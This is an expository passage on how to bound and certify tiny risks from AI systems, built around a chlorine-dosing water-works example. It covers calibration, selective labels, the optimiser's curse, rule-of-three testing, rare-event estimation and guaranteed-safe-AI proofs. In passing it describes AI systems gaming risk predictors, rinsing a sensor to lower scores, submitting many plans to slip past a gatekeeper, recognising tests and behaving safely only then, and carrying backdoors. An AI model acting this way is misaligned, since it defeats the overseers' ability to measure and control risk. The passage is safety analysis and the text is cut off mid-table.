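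Recalibration, which fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies, did much better on this measure, reducing GPT's gap to 0.01. But it doesn't change the order of the forecasts, and GPT's reviewers scored a successful solution above a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The recalibrated forecasts were therefore close to the useless average described above. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, report better calibration and better ordering across eight benchmarks from a simple model that uses features of the agent's whole run instead of its stated confidence.

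Newer models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read only the description of a command-line task and estimated their chance of completing it. On the harder of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 41.

These results concern task failure, which is different from harm. Most failed software patches hurt nobody, and an AI system can cause harm by succeeding at its task, as when it carries out a cyberattack. The failure rates were also well above 10%, so the studies can't show how well a model would estimate a risk of 1 in 10,000. They do give a reason to expect models to underestimate risk.

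A few studies come closer. *NEXUS* (2026) trained a small statistical model to predict whether an agent's plan is unsafe from nine features, such as the plan's length and whether it includes irreversible steps. Recalibration reduced the model's calibration error by a factor of about 6.5. But the benchmark had only 428 synthetic cases, about 64 of them in the final test, and nobody carried out the plans to see what would happen. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) predicted the risk level of an agent's next action from the model's internal activations. For one model, it was right in 90.3% of 987 cases, but 818 of the correct answers were for low-risk actions and only 24 for medium-risk ones.

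*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) compared forecasts with what models then did. Models were placed in a sandbox with one tool that carried out a harmful act and another that declined it. The probability that a model chose the harmful option in a multiple-choice question almost perfectly predicted how often it used the harmful tool. The paper limits this finding to its constrained set-up. The finding also concerns only what a model will do, while a risk score has to predict what will happen in the world afterwards.

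### Blocked actions have no outcome

If the gatekeeper blocks a dose because its score is 1 in 50, nobody finds out whether the dose would have done harm. The predictor could overstate such risks a hundredfold, and the only sign would be many blocked doses. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have an observed outcome (a "label"). *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medicine has long had the same problem with diagnostic tests, since doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they select for further examination.

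Unlimited data of the same kind would not solve the problem of unrecorded outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example, restated here in terms of harm. Suppose outcomes are recorded for a quarter of all cases, and half of these were harmful. One predictor always forecasts harm and another never does, so each is wrong in half the recorded cases. If all the unrecorded cases were harmless, the predictor that never forecasts harm is wrong in only 12.5% of all cases and the other in 87.5%. If they were all harmful, the figures swap, but the records stay the same, so we can't tell from them which predictor is more accurate.

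The best remedy is to carry out a random sample of the blocked actions. If the plant tries one blocked dose in 100, each result stands for 100 blocked doses. To keep the town safe, it could add these doses to a holding tank, measure the chlorine and drain the tank. A software agent's blocked actions could run in a copy of the computer system. Actions that affect people often have no such substitute.

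To choose among expensive trials or investigations, Mansouri ranks the missing outcomes by how much learning each one would reduce uncertainty about the largest errors, relative to its cost. In tests on loans whose repayment was already known, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% when the same share was recovered at random.

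Mansouri assumes a limit on how far the odds of harm in the cases that stay hidden can differ from those in similar cases with a known outcome. If harm followed 1 in 1,000 of the doses that went ahead, and the odds for similar blocked doses differ by at most a factor of 10, the risk of the blocked doses is between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The factor of 10 can't be estimated from the data. The method also requires that some similar doses went ahead, so it can't be used for a kind of dose that the gatekeeper always blocks. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the same objection to standard statistical corrections. Data from plants with different limits could help, because one plant may allow doses that another blocks.

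An expert can also gain from a false forecast when some outcomes are never observed. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The expert earns points for improving the forecast of whichever option the company picks. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind and the expert earns nothing. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point. Chen and colleagues prove that experts have a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if the company gives every option a nonzero chance of being chosen.

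Without such random choices, a scoring rule can reward honesty about much less. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. A rule that must also reward good recommendations can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected utility, not about the probability of a particular outcome. Rewarding accuracy about that probability would favour actions with predictable results, even if those results are bad. Similarly, a predictor that learned only from the doses it approved might learn to overstate the risk of any dose whose effects were hard to foresee.

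### A published score changes what people do

Suppose a valve is sticking, and tonight's dose has a 1 in 100 chance of causing harm if nobody inspects the valve. An operator inspects it whenever the published risk score is at least 1 in 1,000, and an inspection reduces the risk to 1 in 10,000. No published score can match the true risk, because any score of at least 1 in 1,000 leads to an inspection that lowers the risk to 1 in 10,000, while any lower score leaves it at 1 in 100.

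Forecasts that affect their own outcomes are called performative. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through such forecasts. He constructs a class of rules that avoids this in his model. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) develops rules for yes-or-no events that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to one that comes true. These rules are of little use for the sticking valve, because no forecast about it comes true.

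Accuracy after deployment can also be a bad guide to whether a predictor is useful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have poor forecasts, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, and the model still looks accurate. The paper also proves, for a simple setting in which everyone or no one previously received treatment, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nothing. If a water works starts inspecting valves because their scores are high, and the inspections prevent failures, those scores should look too high afterwards.

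A better approach is to publish two scores, one for the dose if nobody inspects and one for the dose if somebody does, and to record whether an inspection took place. To check the first score, the plant needs hours when nobody acts on it. The plant could hide a random sample of scores from the operators, at least where the stakes are low or a backup is ready. Comparing those hours with the others would also show whether publishing the scores prevents any harm, which a calibration test can't do.

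### Harm that comes late or has several possible causes

The outlet sensor detects excess chlorine within the hour, but illness from long exposure might take years to appear, and a doctor in another town might record it. Mansouri mentions a similar problem in medicine, where a hospital never learns what happened to patients who receive later care elsewhere.

Delays in discovering harm make a risk score that is too low look more accurate than it is. If only a fifth of harms come to light in the first year, 10,000 actions with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 will show about two harms by then instead of ten. Suppose a predictor had scored each action at 1 in 10,000. If those scores were right, the average would be one harm, and two or more would still occur by chance 26% of the time. The plant can correct for the delay if older records show how long such harms take to surface. A new kind of AI system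 has no such records, so its early results deserve little weight.

The usual solution is to score an earlier event that leads to the harm, such as chlorine above 4 mg. This gives quick and clear outcomes, but the link from chlorine to illness becomes another assumption. Matching the plant's logs to medical records can test that assumption over time.

Attributing harm to a particular dose is harder. If a few more people in town have stomach trouble, no one can tell from the logs which of them would have been ill anyway. Comparing towns randomly assigned to the AI system or to the older controller could reveal the average effect, but not which dose harmed whom. The comparison can therefore test the total of the AI system's scores for a year, but not the individual scores.

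### Forecasters with something to gain

A company that wants its AI system approved, or an AI system trained to get its plans past a gatekeeper, may gain from low risk scores. Jain and Perchet study an expert who knows the true probabilities, has a stake in the decision and must pass a calibration test. The expert can pass the test and still mislead people by giving high and low risks the same score.

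Suppose nine doses in ten have a risk of 1 in 10,000, the rest have a risk of 5 in 1,000, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. A predictor that reported these risks accurately would lead the gatekeeper to block a tenth of the doses. One that misreported them could score every dose at the average, 5.9 in 10,000. The gatekeeper would then allow every dose, and the predictor would still pass the calibration test. Over 10,000 proposals, the plant's expected number of harms would be about six instead of one.

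Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a calibration test, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts partly at random. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot game, but that test examines the forecaster's whole theory, not only the forecasts he made. An AI predictor is easier to examine this way than a human expert, because auditors can run it on situations that never occurred.

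The most practical remedy is competition. A rival predictor that separated the dangerous doses from the ordinary ones would beat the merged scores by about 0.0009 nats per dose, or 9 nats over 10,000 doses. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves a related result for predictors that advise on a decision. If they compete for a fixed total reward, and the decision-maker acts on the most favourable forecast for each action, the decision-maker chooses the best action in equilibrium. Competition works only if the predictors try to outscore each other. Two copies of the same model might do better by agreeing, and a predictor whose goals depend more on the decision than on its score needs a different incentive. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes payments that compensate experts for decisions they dislike, but it is not obvious what would compensate an AI system.

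### Picking the plan with the lowest score

Picking the plan with the lowest score tends to pick one whose risk the predictor has underestimated, as with the 1,000 doses in the earlier example. The effect can be large even when most errors are small. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a true risk of 1 in a million, and the natural logarithm of each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical score is then wrong by a factor of two or three. The lowest of the 1,000 errors averages 3.24 standard deviations below zero, which corresponds to a score about 25 times too low (e^3.24 ≈ 25). The plan that looks safest will therefore have a score of about 1 in 25 million.

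Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth zero, but the best-looking one appears to be worth 0.85 standard deviations above zero.

An AI system can get an unsafe plan past a gatekeeper by submitting many plans. Suppose the risk limit is 10⁻⁸, every plan has a true risk of 10⁻⁷, and each has about a 1% chance of passing because the predictor underestimates its risk. A system that can submit 1,000 plans will almost certainly get one approved, even though its risk is ten times the limit. A second predictor with independent errors would reject that plan 99 times out of 100. Predictors with shared blind spots would offer less protection, and the number of attempts still needs a limit, because enough attempts will get a plan past both.

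Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the average for similar options. If the logarithms of the true risks vary as much as the errors do, the correction halves each estimate's distance from the average. Without it, the true risk of the safest-looking of 1,000 plans would typically be about ten times its score. The correction requires knowing how much the true risks vary and how the errors are distributed.

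The optimiser's curse is one form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four forms, and the other three can be worse. A search for low scores may lead to unusual dosing schedules on which nobody has tested the predictor. The AI system may lower the score without lowering the risk, for example by rinsing the outlet sensor with clean water. The system may also learn the predictor's weaknesses and exploit them deliberately.

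How bad this gets depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the errors follow a normal distribution, the measure loses its value only slowly as selection becomes stricter. If extreme errors are more common, strict selection can make the outcome worse. For one such case, the paper calculates that choosing from less than the top 14% of candidates may be counterproductive even when the correlation between the measure and the goal is 0.99. Picking the best of 1,000 plans is much stricter, because it selects the top 0.1%. Choosing at random among the plans that pass may be safer. Anyone who checks the score afterwards needs to know how many plans the AI system compared.

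## How small a risk can testing establish?

Testers can check a safety claim by checking individual risk scores or by running the whole system and counting the harms. If an AI system has chosen the chlorine doses at the water works for ten years and the level in the water has never exceeded 4 mg per litre, that record supports an upper limit on the risk even if nobody trusts the predictor, though the limit is surprisingly high.

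### The rule of three

Suppose each dose has the same probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. The probability of n harmless doses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If the true risk were above the limit, fewer than one plant in 20 would get through n doses without a harm.

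Ten years of hourly doses make 87,600 trials, so the limit is 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per dose. That allows 0.3 harms a year, so ten years without a harm can't rule out an overdose every three or four years. To support the hourly limit of 10⁻⁸ from the earlier example, the plant would have to run for about 34,000 years without a harm. A limit of 10⁻⁹ an hour would take about 340,000 years, or 340 years at a thousand identical plants. A single harm raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test would need over 50% more trials to support the same claim.

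The amount of testing needed also depends on the confidence level. The self-driving car's million miles without a failure support a failure rate below one in a million miles with only 63% confidence. For 95% confidence, the car would need to drive three million miles without a failure.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

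Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. A single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

They also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six recorded stages of repair. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers need a long run without failures after the last repair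 before they can trust the program. An AI developer who retrains a model after a failure also needs a long run of new testing, because the retrained model may behave differently in situations where the old one was safe.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

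Slow systems are a partial exception. The water works needs only one dose an hour, so if the software takes a tenth of a second to choose a dose, a computer could run the required 300 million trials in just under a year. Butler and Finelli mention this possibility but warn that slow systems usually need more computing time per decision, and that someone must also check each answer. The trials would also use a simulated plant, so a mistake in the simulator would affect all 300 million.

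*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive to show that it matches or beats human drivers in the United States. The third column below assumes no failures and 95% confidence. The last column assumes that the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, and gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of showing that they are safer.

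| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show that cars 20% safer are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Testing before a car goes on sale can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about crashes, but very little about deaths. A large commercial fleet could cover these distances much sooner, but by then the public would already be exposed to the risk.

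### What prior knowledge can add

The rule of three uses only the test record, but engineers usually know more than that. They can include that knowledge as a Bayesian prior, in this case a belief about the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with a particular kind of complete ignorance, and then sees t₀ hours without failure, should give the system a probability of

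t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, it has a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 more. For a 50% chance of lasting a billion more, it must first run for a billion.

In a simple version of their model, prior knowledge acts like b extra hours of clean running, and t₀ in the formula becomes b + t₀. For a 50% chance of a million further hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test, b has to be 999,000, so almost all the confidence comes from prior knowledge.

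Evidence equivalent to 999,000 hours could come from identical controllers doing the same job at many other plants. A good development record is much weaker evidence. If ten earlier projects using the same method all met their reliability target, and we began with no view about the method, the probability that the next project will meet it is only 11/12. Physical knowledge can be much stronger evidence. If the pump is too small to raise the chlorine above 4 mg, that is better evidence than any realistic test of the software could provide.

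Another solution is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s under which nobody could assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Separate safety equipment had to provide any further reduction in risk.

The water works could add a shut-off valve with its own chlorine sensor. Ten years without an overdose support a limit of 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ overdoses per hour. If the valve fails at most once in 10,000 overdoses, the combined risk is at most 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is below 10⁻⁸. Engineers could support the valve's figure with about 30,000 test-bench trials without a failure. Since each limit has 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

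This calculation assumes the valve works as well in a real overdose as on the bench. A power cut might both cause the overdose and disable the valve. A second AI system used as the backup would have a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for all of them.

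### Looking for rare failures

Random testing spends most of its effort on ordinary cases. In adversarial search, human testers or an optimisation program look for inputs that cause harm. This can find a fault that random testing would be very unlikely to reach, but it doesn't show how often the fault would occur in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter and can also miss real ones by trying the wrong inputs. A search that tries n inputs and finds no failures does not count as n clean trials, because its inputs are not a random sample of real use.

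In importance sampling, the tester searches for dangerous cases, makes them more common in the test than in real use, and gives each a smaller weight to correct for this. In the earlier valve-fault example, the tester could include the one-in-a-million fault in half of 20,000 simulated hours. Faulty hours would then be 500,000 times as common as in reality, so each would get a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and 100 overdoses would again give a risk of 100 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 20,000 = 10⁻⁸ an hour. To set the weights, the tester must know how common each case is in real use. If the search misses the most dangerous cases, the estimate will probably be too low.

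Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often a small language model would choose a particular token, or piece of text, as its most likely next output. The inputs came from a specified distribution. One group of methods, called importance sampling, searched for inputs that produced the token and corrected for how unlikely those inputs were. The other extrapolated from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

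One of the extrapolation methods splits the model's internal state for each input into two parts, one that matters for the chosen token and the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 real inputs give a million artificial states. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that it only makes them uncorrelated, and that it tends to overestimate rare events.

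Parulekar and Liu studied tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. In this range, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. A safety certificate based on that estimate would miss the risk entirely. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real deployment.

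Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats the process with a stricter standard. If one state in ten passes at each of eight stages, the estimate is 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. The method relies on a fitted model of which internal states are realistic.

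When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat the older extrapolation method on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate, an error a regulator might reasonably prefer. But these models are tiny, and producing a certain token is much easier to define than causing harm. So far, the results don't support a risk figure for a commercial AI system.

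### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that gets a safe answer once might get a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues use this variation to learn from tests in which nothing went wrong. They measure the probability of a dangerous answer to each test request, then forecast the highest such probability among the requests in a much larger deployment.

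The forecast relies on a regular pattern among the worst requests. Let p be the probability of a dangerous answer to the worst request in a group of a given size. In an example with invented numbers, −ln p is 8 for the worst request in 100 and 4 for the worst in 1,000. If −ln p keeps halving with each tenfold increase in group size, it will be 2 for the worst in 10,000 and 1 for the worst in 100,000. These four values correspond to probabilities of 0.03%, 1.8%, 14% and 37%. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten riskiest test requests. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, explains why such a pattern is common but doesn't guarantee it in a particular case.

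Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. When they measured the probability of one specific harmful text, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

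A more realistic experiment counted an answer as a success if it contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by an average of only 5 percentage points, but a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

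The method is useful for deciding whether a model needs more work before release. It doesn't give an upper limit on the risk, because the test data don't rule out a separate kind of failure that appears only once in a million requests. The experiments also covered only deployments up to a thousand times the size of the tests, while popular AI systems answer billions of requests.

### Certifying a system without opening it

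In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose turning statistical tests into a legal certificate. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand, such as glare or a scratched camera lens. In the second stage, the developer shows that the system meets the limit, without having to reveal how the system works. This sensibly separates the political question of how much risk to accept from the technical question of how much risk the system poses. A regulator could repeat the test after every software update.

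The second stage uses two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA starts with one input that the system classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian. It makes many randomly altered copies and records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer for each. If these values follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA calculates how often the system's confidence in a wrong answer would be high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

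Some evidence suggests that RoMA works for moderate risks. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, its results were within 1% of exact calculations. In a test with typing errors in a language model's input, it estimated robustness at 94.44% when the true value was 94.61%, even though the normality assumption failed. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times as large as a risk of 10⁻⁹.

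Levy and Perl nevertheless use 10⁻⁹ per operating hour as the target in their main example, an automatic braking system. They describe how the certification would work but report no measured failure rate. For a margin of error t and a probability α that the limit is wrong, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

sampled inputs. With t = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Even at a million pictures a second, the test would take some 73,000 years. Simply counting failures would need 4.6 billion clean trials, which is far fewer but still a great many.

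The normality assumption is also hard to check for risks this small. A risk of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a value six standard deviations from the average, but a sample of 1,000 rarely contains values much beyond three. If one disturbance in a million triggered a separate fault, 1,000 samples would miss it 99.9% of the time, even though the fault would occur a thousand times more often than the limit allows.

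The certificate covers random disturbances within the agreed range, but not deliberate attacks, unfamiliar situations or changes in the environment after the test. It also doesn't count a pedestrian whom the camera system misses even in clear conditions, because gRoMA starts from inputs that the system already classifies correctly. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the methods are still academic tools and that language models often violate the normality assumption. The proposal seems more promising for a camera with a permitted failure rate of 1 in 1,000 than for a system that must almost never fail.

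### Probabilistic rather than absolute safety

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for accepting a small, proven risk in embodied AI systems, which act through a physical machine such as a car or a household robot. Proving that such a machine is safe in every situation takes too much computation, or forces engineers to make it overly cautious. Simulation is easier but can understate the risk if the simulator differs from the world. The paper therefore proposes that developers prove that the average probability of failure, weighted by how often each situation occurs, is below a threshold. They would then improve the system and lower the threshold.

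Showing that risk is below a threshold is more realistic than proving perfect safety. Nobody has proved that a self-driving car will never crash, and society accepts some risk from human drivers. But a statistical proof needs enough data from the right conditions. The paper mentions thresholds of 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft. By the rule of three, establishing these with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials and 3 billion flight hours, respectively, without a failure. For aircraft, most of the evidence would have to come from something other than counting failures.

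### When use differs from testing

All these methods assume that the tests resemble real use. If no situation is more than k times as common in real use as in testing, the risk rises by at most a factor of k. Suppose the flow is low in 1% of hours during testing and in 10% the following summer, and nothing else becomes more common. The water works' limit then rises from 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ to at most 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per dose. No such factor exists for situations that never occurred in testing. If such situations make up 1% of hours and carry a risk of 1 in 1,000, they add 10⁻⁵ to the average hourly risk, a thousand times the gatekeeper's limit.

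Minor changes in how a prompt is written can affect whether a language model complies with a harmful request. Levy and Perl cite earlier work, which Perl co-wrote, in which leading models switched between refusing and complying at rates of 5–20% after such changes. A test that uses only one version of each request could easily give the wrong impression.

Attackers are a harder problem because they choose the situation. A phrase that makes a chatbot give dangerous advice might occur by chance in one conversation in a billion, but an attacker who knows it can use it every time. Jones and colleagues study only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers. A paper by He and colleagues suggests assuming the reasonable worst case for people who react to the system, and using ordinary frequencies for things like the weather. This makes a safety claim more credible, but someone still has to decide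 which attacks are reasonable to expect.

Even a representative sample of tests can mislead if the AI system recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models can recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. Suppose a system causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 real uses, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves safely in them. Testers will see harm in only 1 of every 100,000 tests on average. A series of 10,000 tests has a 90% chance of showing no harm, in which case the rule of three would put the risk at no more than 3 in 10,000. That limit is supposed to hold 95% of the time, but here it would be wrong nine times out of ten, and running more tests of the same kind would not fix it.

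Testers can make it harder for an AI system to recognize a test by replaying real requests or by testing inside the working system. At the water works, they could feed the system live sensor readings and secretly divert some of its doses to the holding tank. Jones and colleagues also suggest applying their forecasts during deployment, using real requests to estimate how much longer a system can run at low risk. This makes the evidence more representative, but some of it arrives only after people have started relying on the system.

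## What would a formal guarantee about the world consist of?

Ten years of testing at the water works without an overdose supports an upper limit of about 1 in 30,000 on the hourly risk of one, and only if conditions stay the same. A proof can establish a much lower limit without the wait, and it can cover conditions that have never occurred. But its conclusion is only as reliable as the mathematical description of the plant that it depends on.

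### Why tests alone are not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues give examples of faults that even long testing can miss. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone who tampers with a model can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger, and make it as hard to find as strong encryption is to break.

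Users can also build a model into larger programs that call it many times and feed its answers back to it. Dalrymple points out in the first ARIA plan that the number of such programs grows even faster than the number of possible prompts, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. He would prefer a guarantee that covers an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

Testing is still necessary, because a proof about the physical world starts from measurements, such as how quickly chlorine disappears from a tank.

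### The definition of guaranteed safe AI

A guaranteed safe AI system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The July 2024 version of their paper sets three conditions:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification with respect to the world model.
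- The world model covers all future effects of the system that matter to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution.

The definition does not restrict how developers build the AI system. The system can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification.

The components are harder to build for some tasks than for others. If an AI system translates software from one programming language to another, the specification can require the new program to behave like the old one and to avoid certain security flaws. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. An AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA would need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, which is far harder to build.

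### A proof for the water works

Suppose the water works keeps its treated water in a tank, and the AI system decides once an hour how much chlorine to add. The concentration, in milligrams per litre, follows the equation

next = (1 − k) × current + dose,

where k is the share of the chlorine that the tank loses during the hour, through chemical reactions and the arrival of fresh water. The engineers have established that k is always at least 0.05, that the pump can add at most 0.105 mg per litre in an hour, and that the tank starts at or below 1.2 mg.

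Under these premises, the concentration can never exceed 2.1 mg. The starting level is below 2.1. If the level is at most 2.1 in any hour, then in the next hour it is at most

0.95 × 2.1 + 0.105 = 1.995 + 0.105 = 2.1.

The same calculation applies to every later hour, so the ceiling holds as long as the premises do. The ceiling of 2.1 is the largest dose divided by the smallest loss, 0.105 / 0.05. At that level, the tank loses at least as much chlorine in an hour as the pump can add.

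The proof doesn't depend on how the AI system chooses its doses. Whether the system is brilliant, faulty or malicious, the level stays at or below 2.1 mg, provided that the system can affect the water only through the pump.

However, the proof of the 4 mg limit works only if k is at least 0.105 / 4, or about 0.026. If cold water slows the chemical reactions and k can fall to 0.02, the ceiling becomes 0.105 / 0.02 = 5.25 mg. An overdose may still never happen, but the premises no longer rule it out.

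Preventing underdosing requires further premises. Suppose k also never exceeds 0.15, the system must add at least 0.03 mg every hour, and the tank starts at or above 0.2 mg. Then the level never drops below 0.2 mg, because 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.2. The AI system could still choose any dose between 0.03 and 0.105 mg.

### Allowing more than the real tank can do

Nobody knows exactly how k varies with the temperature, the weather and the town's demand for water, so the proof of the 2.1 mg ceiling allows k to take any value from 0.05 to 1 in any hour, including sequences that no real tank would produce. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Any limit that holds for everything in the model therefore also holds for the real tank.

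A more realistic model can be worse for this purpose. If k averages 0.08, a model that fixes k at 0.08 may predict ordinary days better. But its ceiling is only about 1.3 mg, and the real level could exceed that during a long run of hours with k near 0.05.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal test for soundness. Whenever the real system can move from one state to another in one step, the model must be able to move in one step from its description of the first state to its description of the second. For example, a model of the tank could have just two descriptions, "at most 2.1 mg" and "above 2.1 mg", with a rule that the first leads only to itself. A tank at 1.9 mg moves to at most 0.95 × 1.9 + 0.105 = 1.91 mg, which still fits the first description. The same is true of every level up to 2.1 mg, so this crude model is sound, and it is enough for the proof.

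The disadvantage of over-approximation is that the model may include dangerous behaviour that never occurs in reality. The verifier will then fail to prove that a safe system is safe, and the plant may have to use smaller doses than safety requires or collect better evidence about k.

### Possibilities without probabilities

Computer scientists call a model nondeterministic if it allows a set of behaviours without assigning them probabilities. Suppose an operator sometimes rinses a filter, and the risk of an overdose is 10⁻⁵ in an hour with a rinse and 10⁻⁹ in any other hour. If the operator rinses the filter in a random 1% of hours, the average risk is about 10⁻⁷ an hour. A nondeterministic model doesn't specify when the operator rinses, so the verifier has to use 10⁻⁵ as the hourly limit. This is a hundred times higher than the average, but it still holds if the operator starts rinsing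 every hour.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people by specifying a set of things that each person might do and requiring the AI system to be safe whichever of them people do. This is easier than predicting human behaviour accurately. A model that did so would probably be too complex to understand, and would amount to a general AI system in its own right.

The set can't include every possible human action, though. If the operator might empty a whole drum of chlorine into the tank, no dosing system can be proved safe. Somebody has to decide which actions to leave out, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

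A single model can use probabilities for some things and sets of possibilities for others. The plant might have good statistics on pump failures but none on sabotage. Researchers call uncertainty with probabilities Bayesian and uncertainty without them Knightian.

### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The water works examples are illustrations.

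| Level | World model | Example for the water works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A controller trained on old plant records |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings are opaque | A neural network that predicts chlorine readings |
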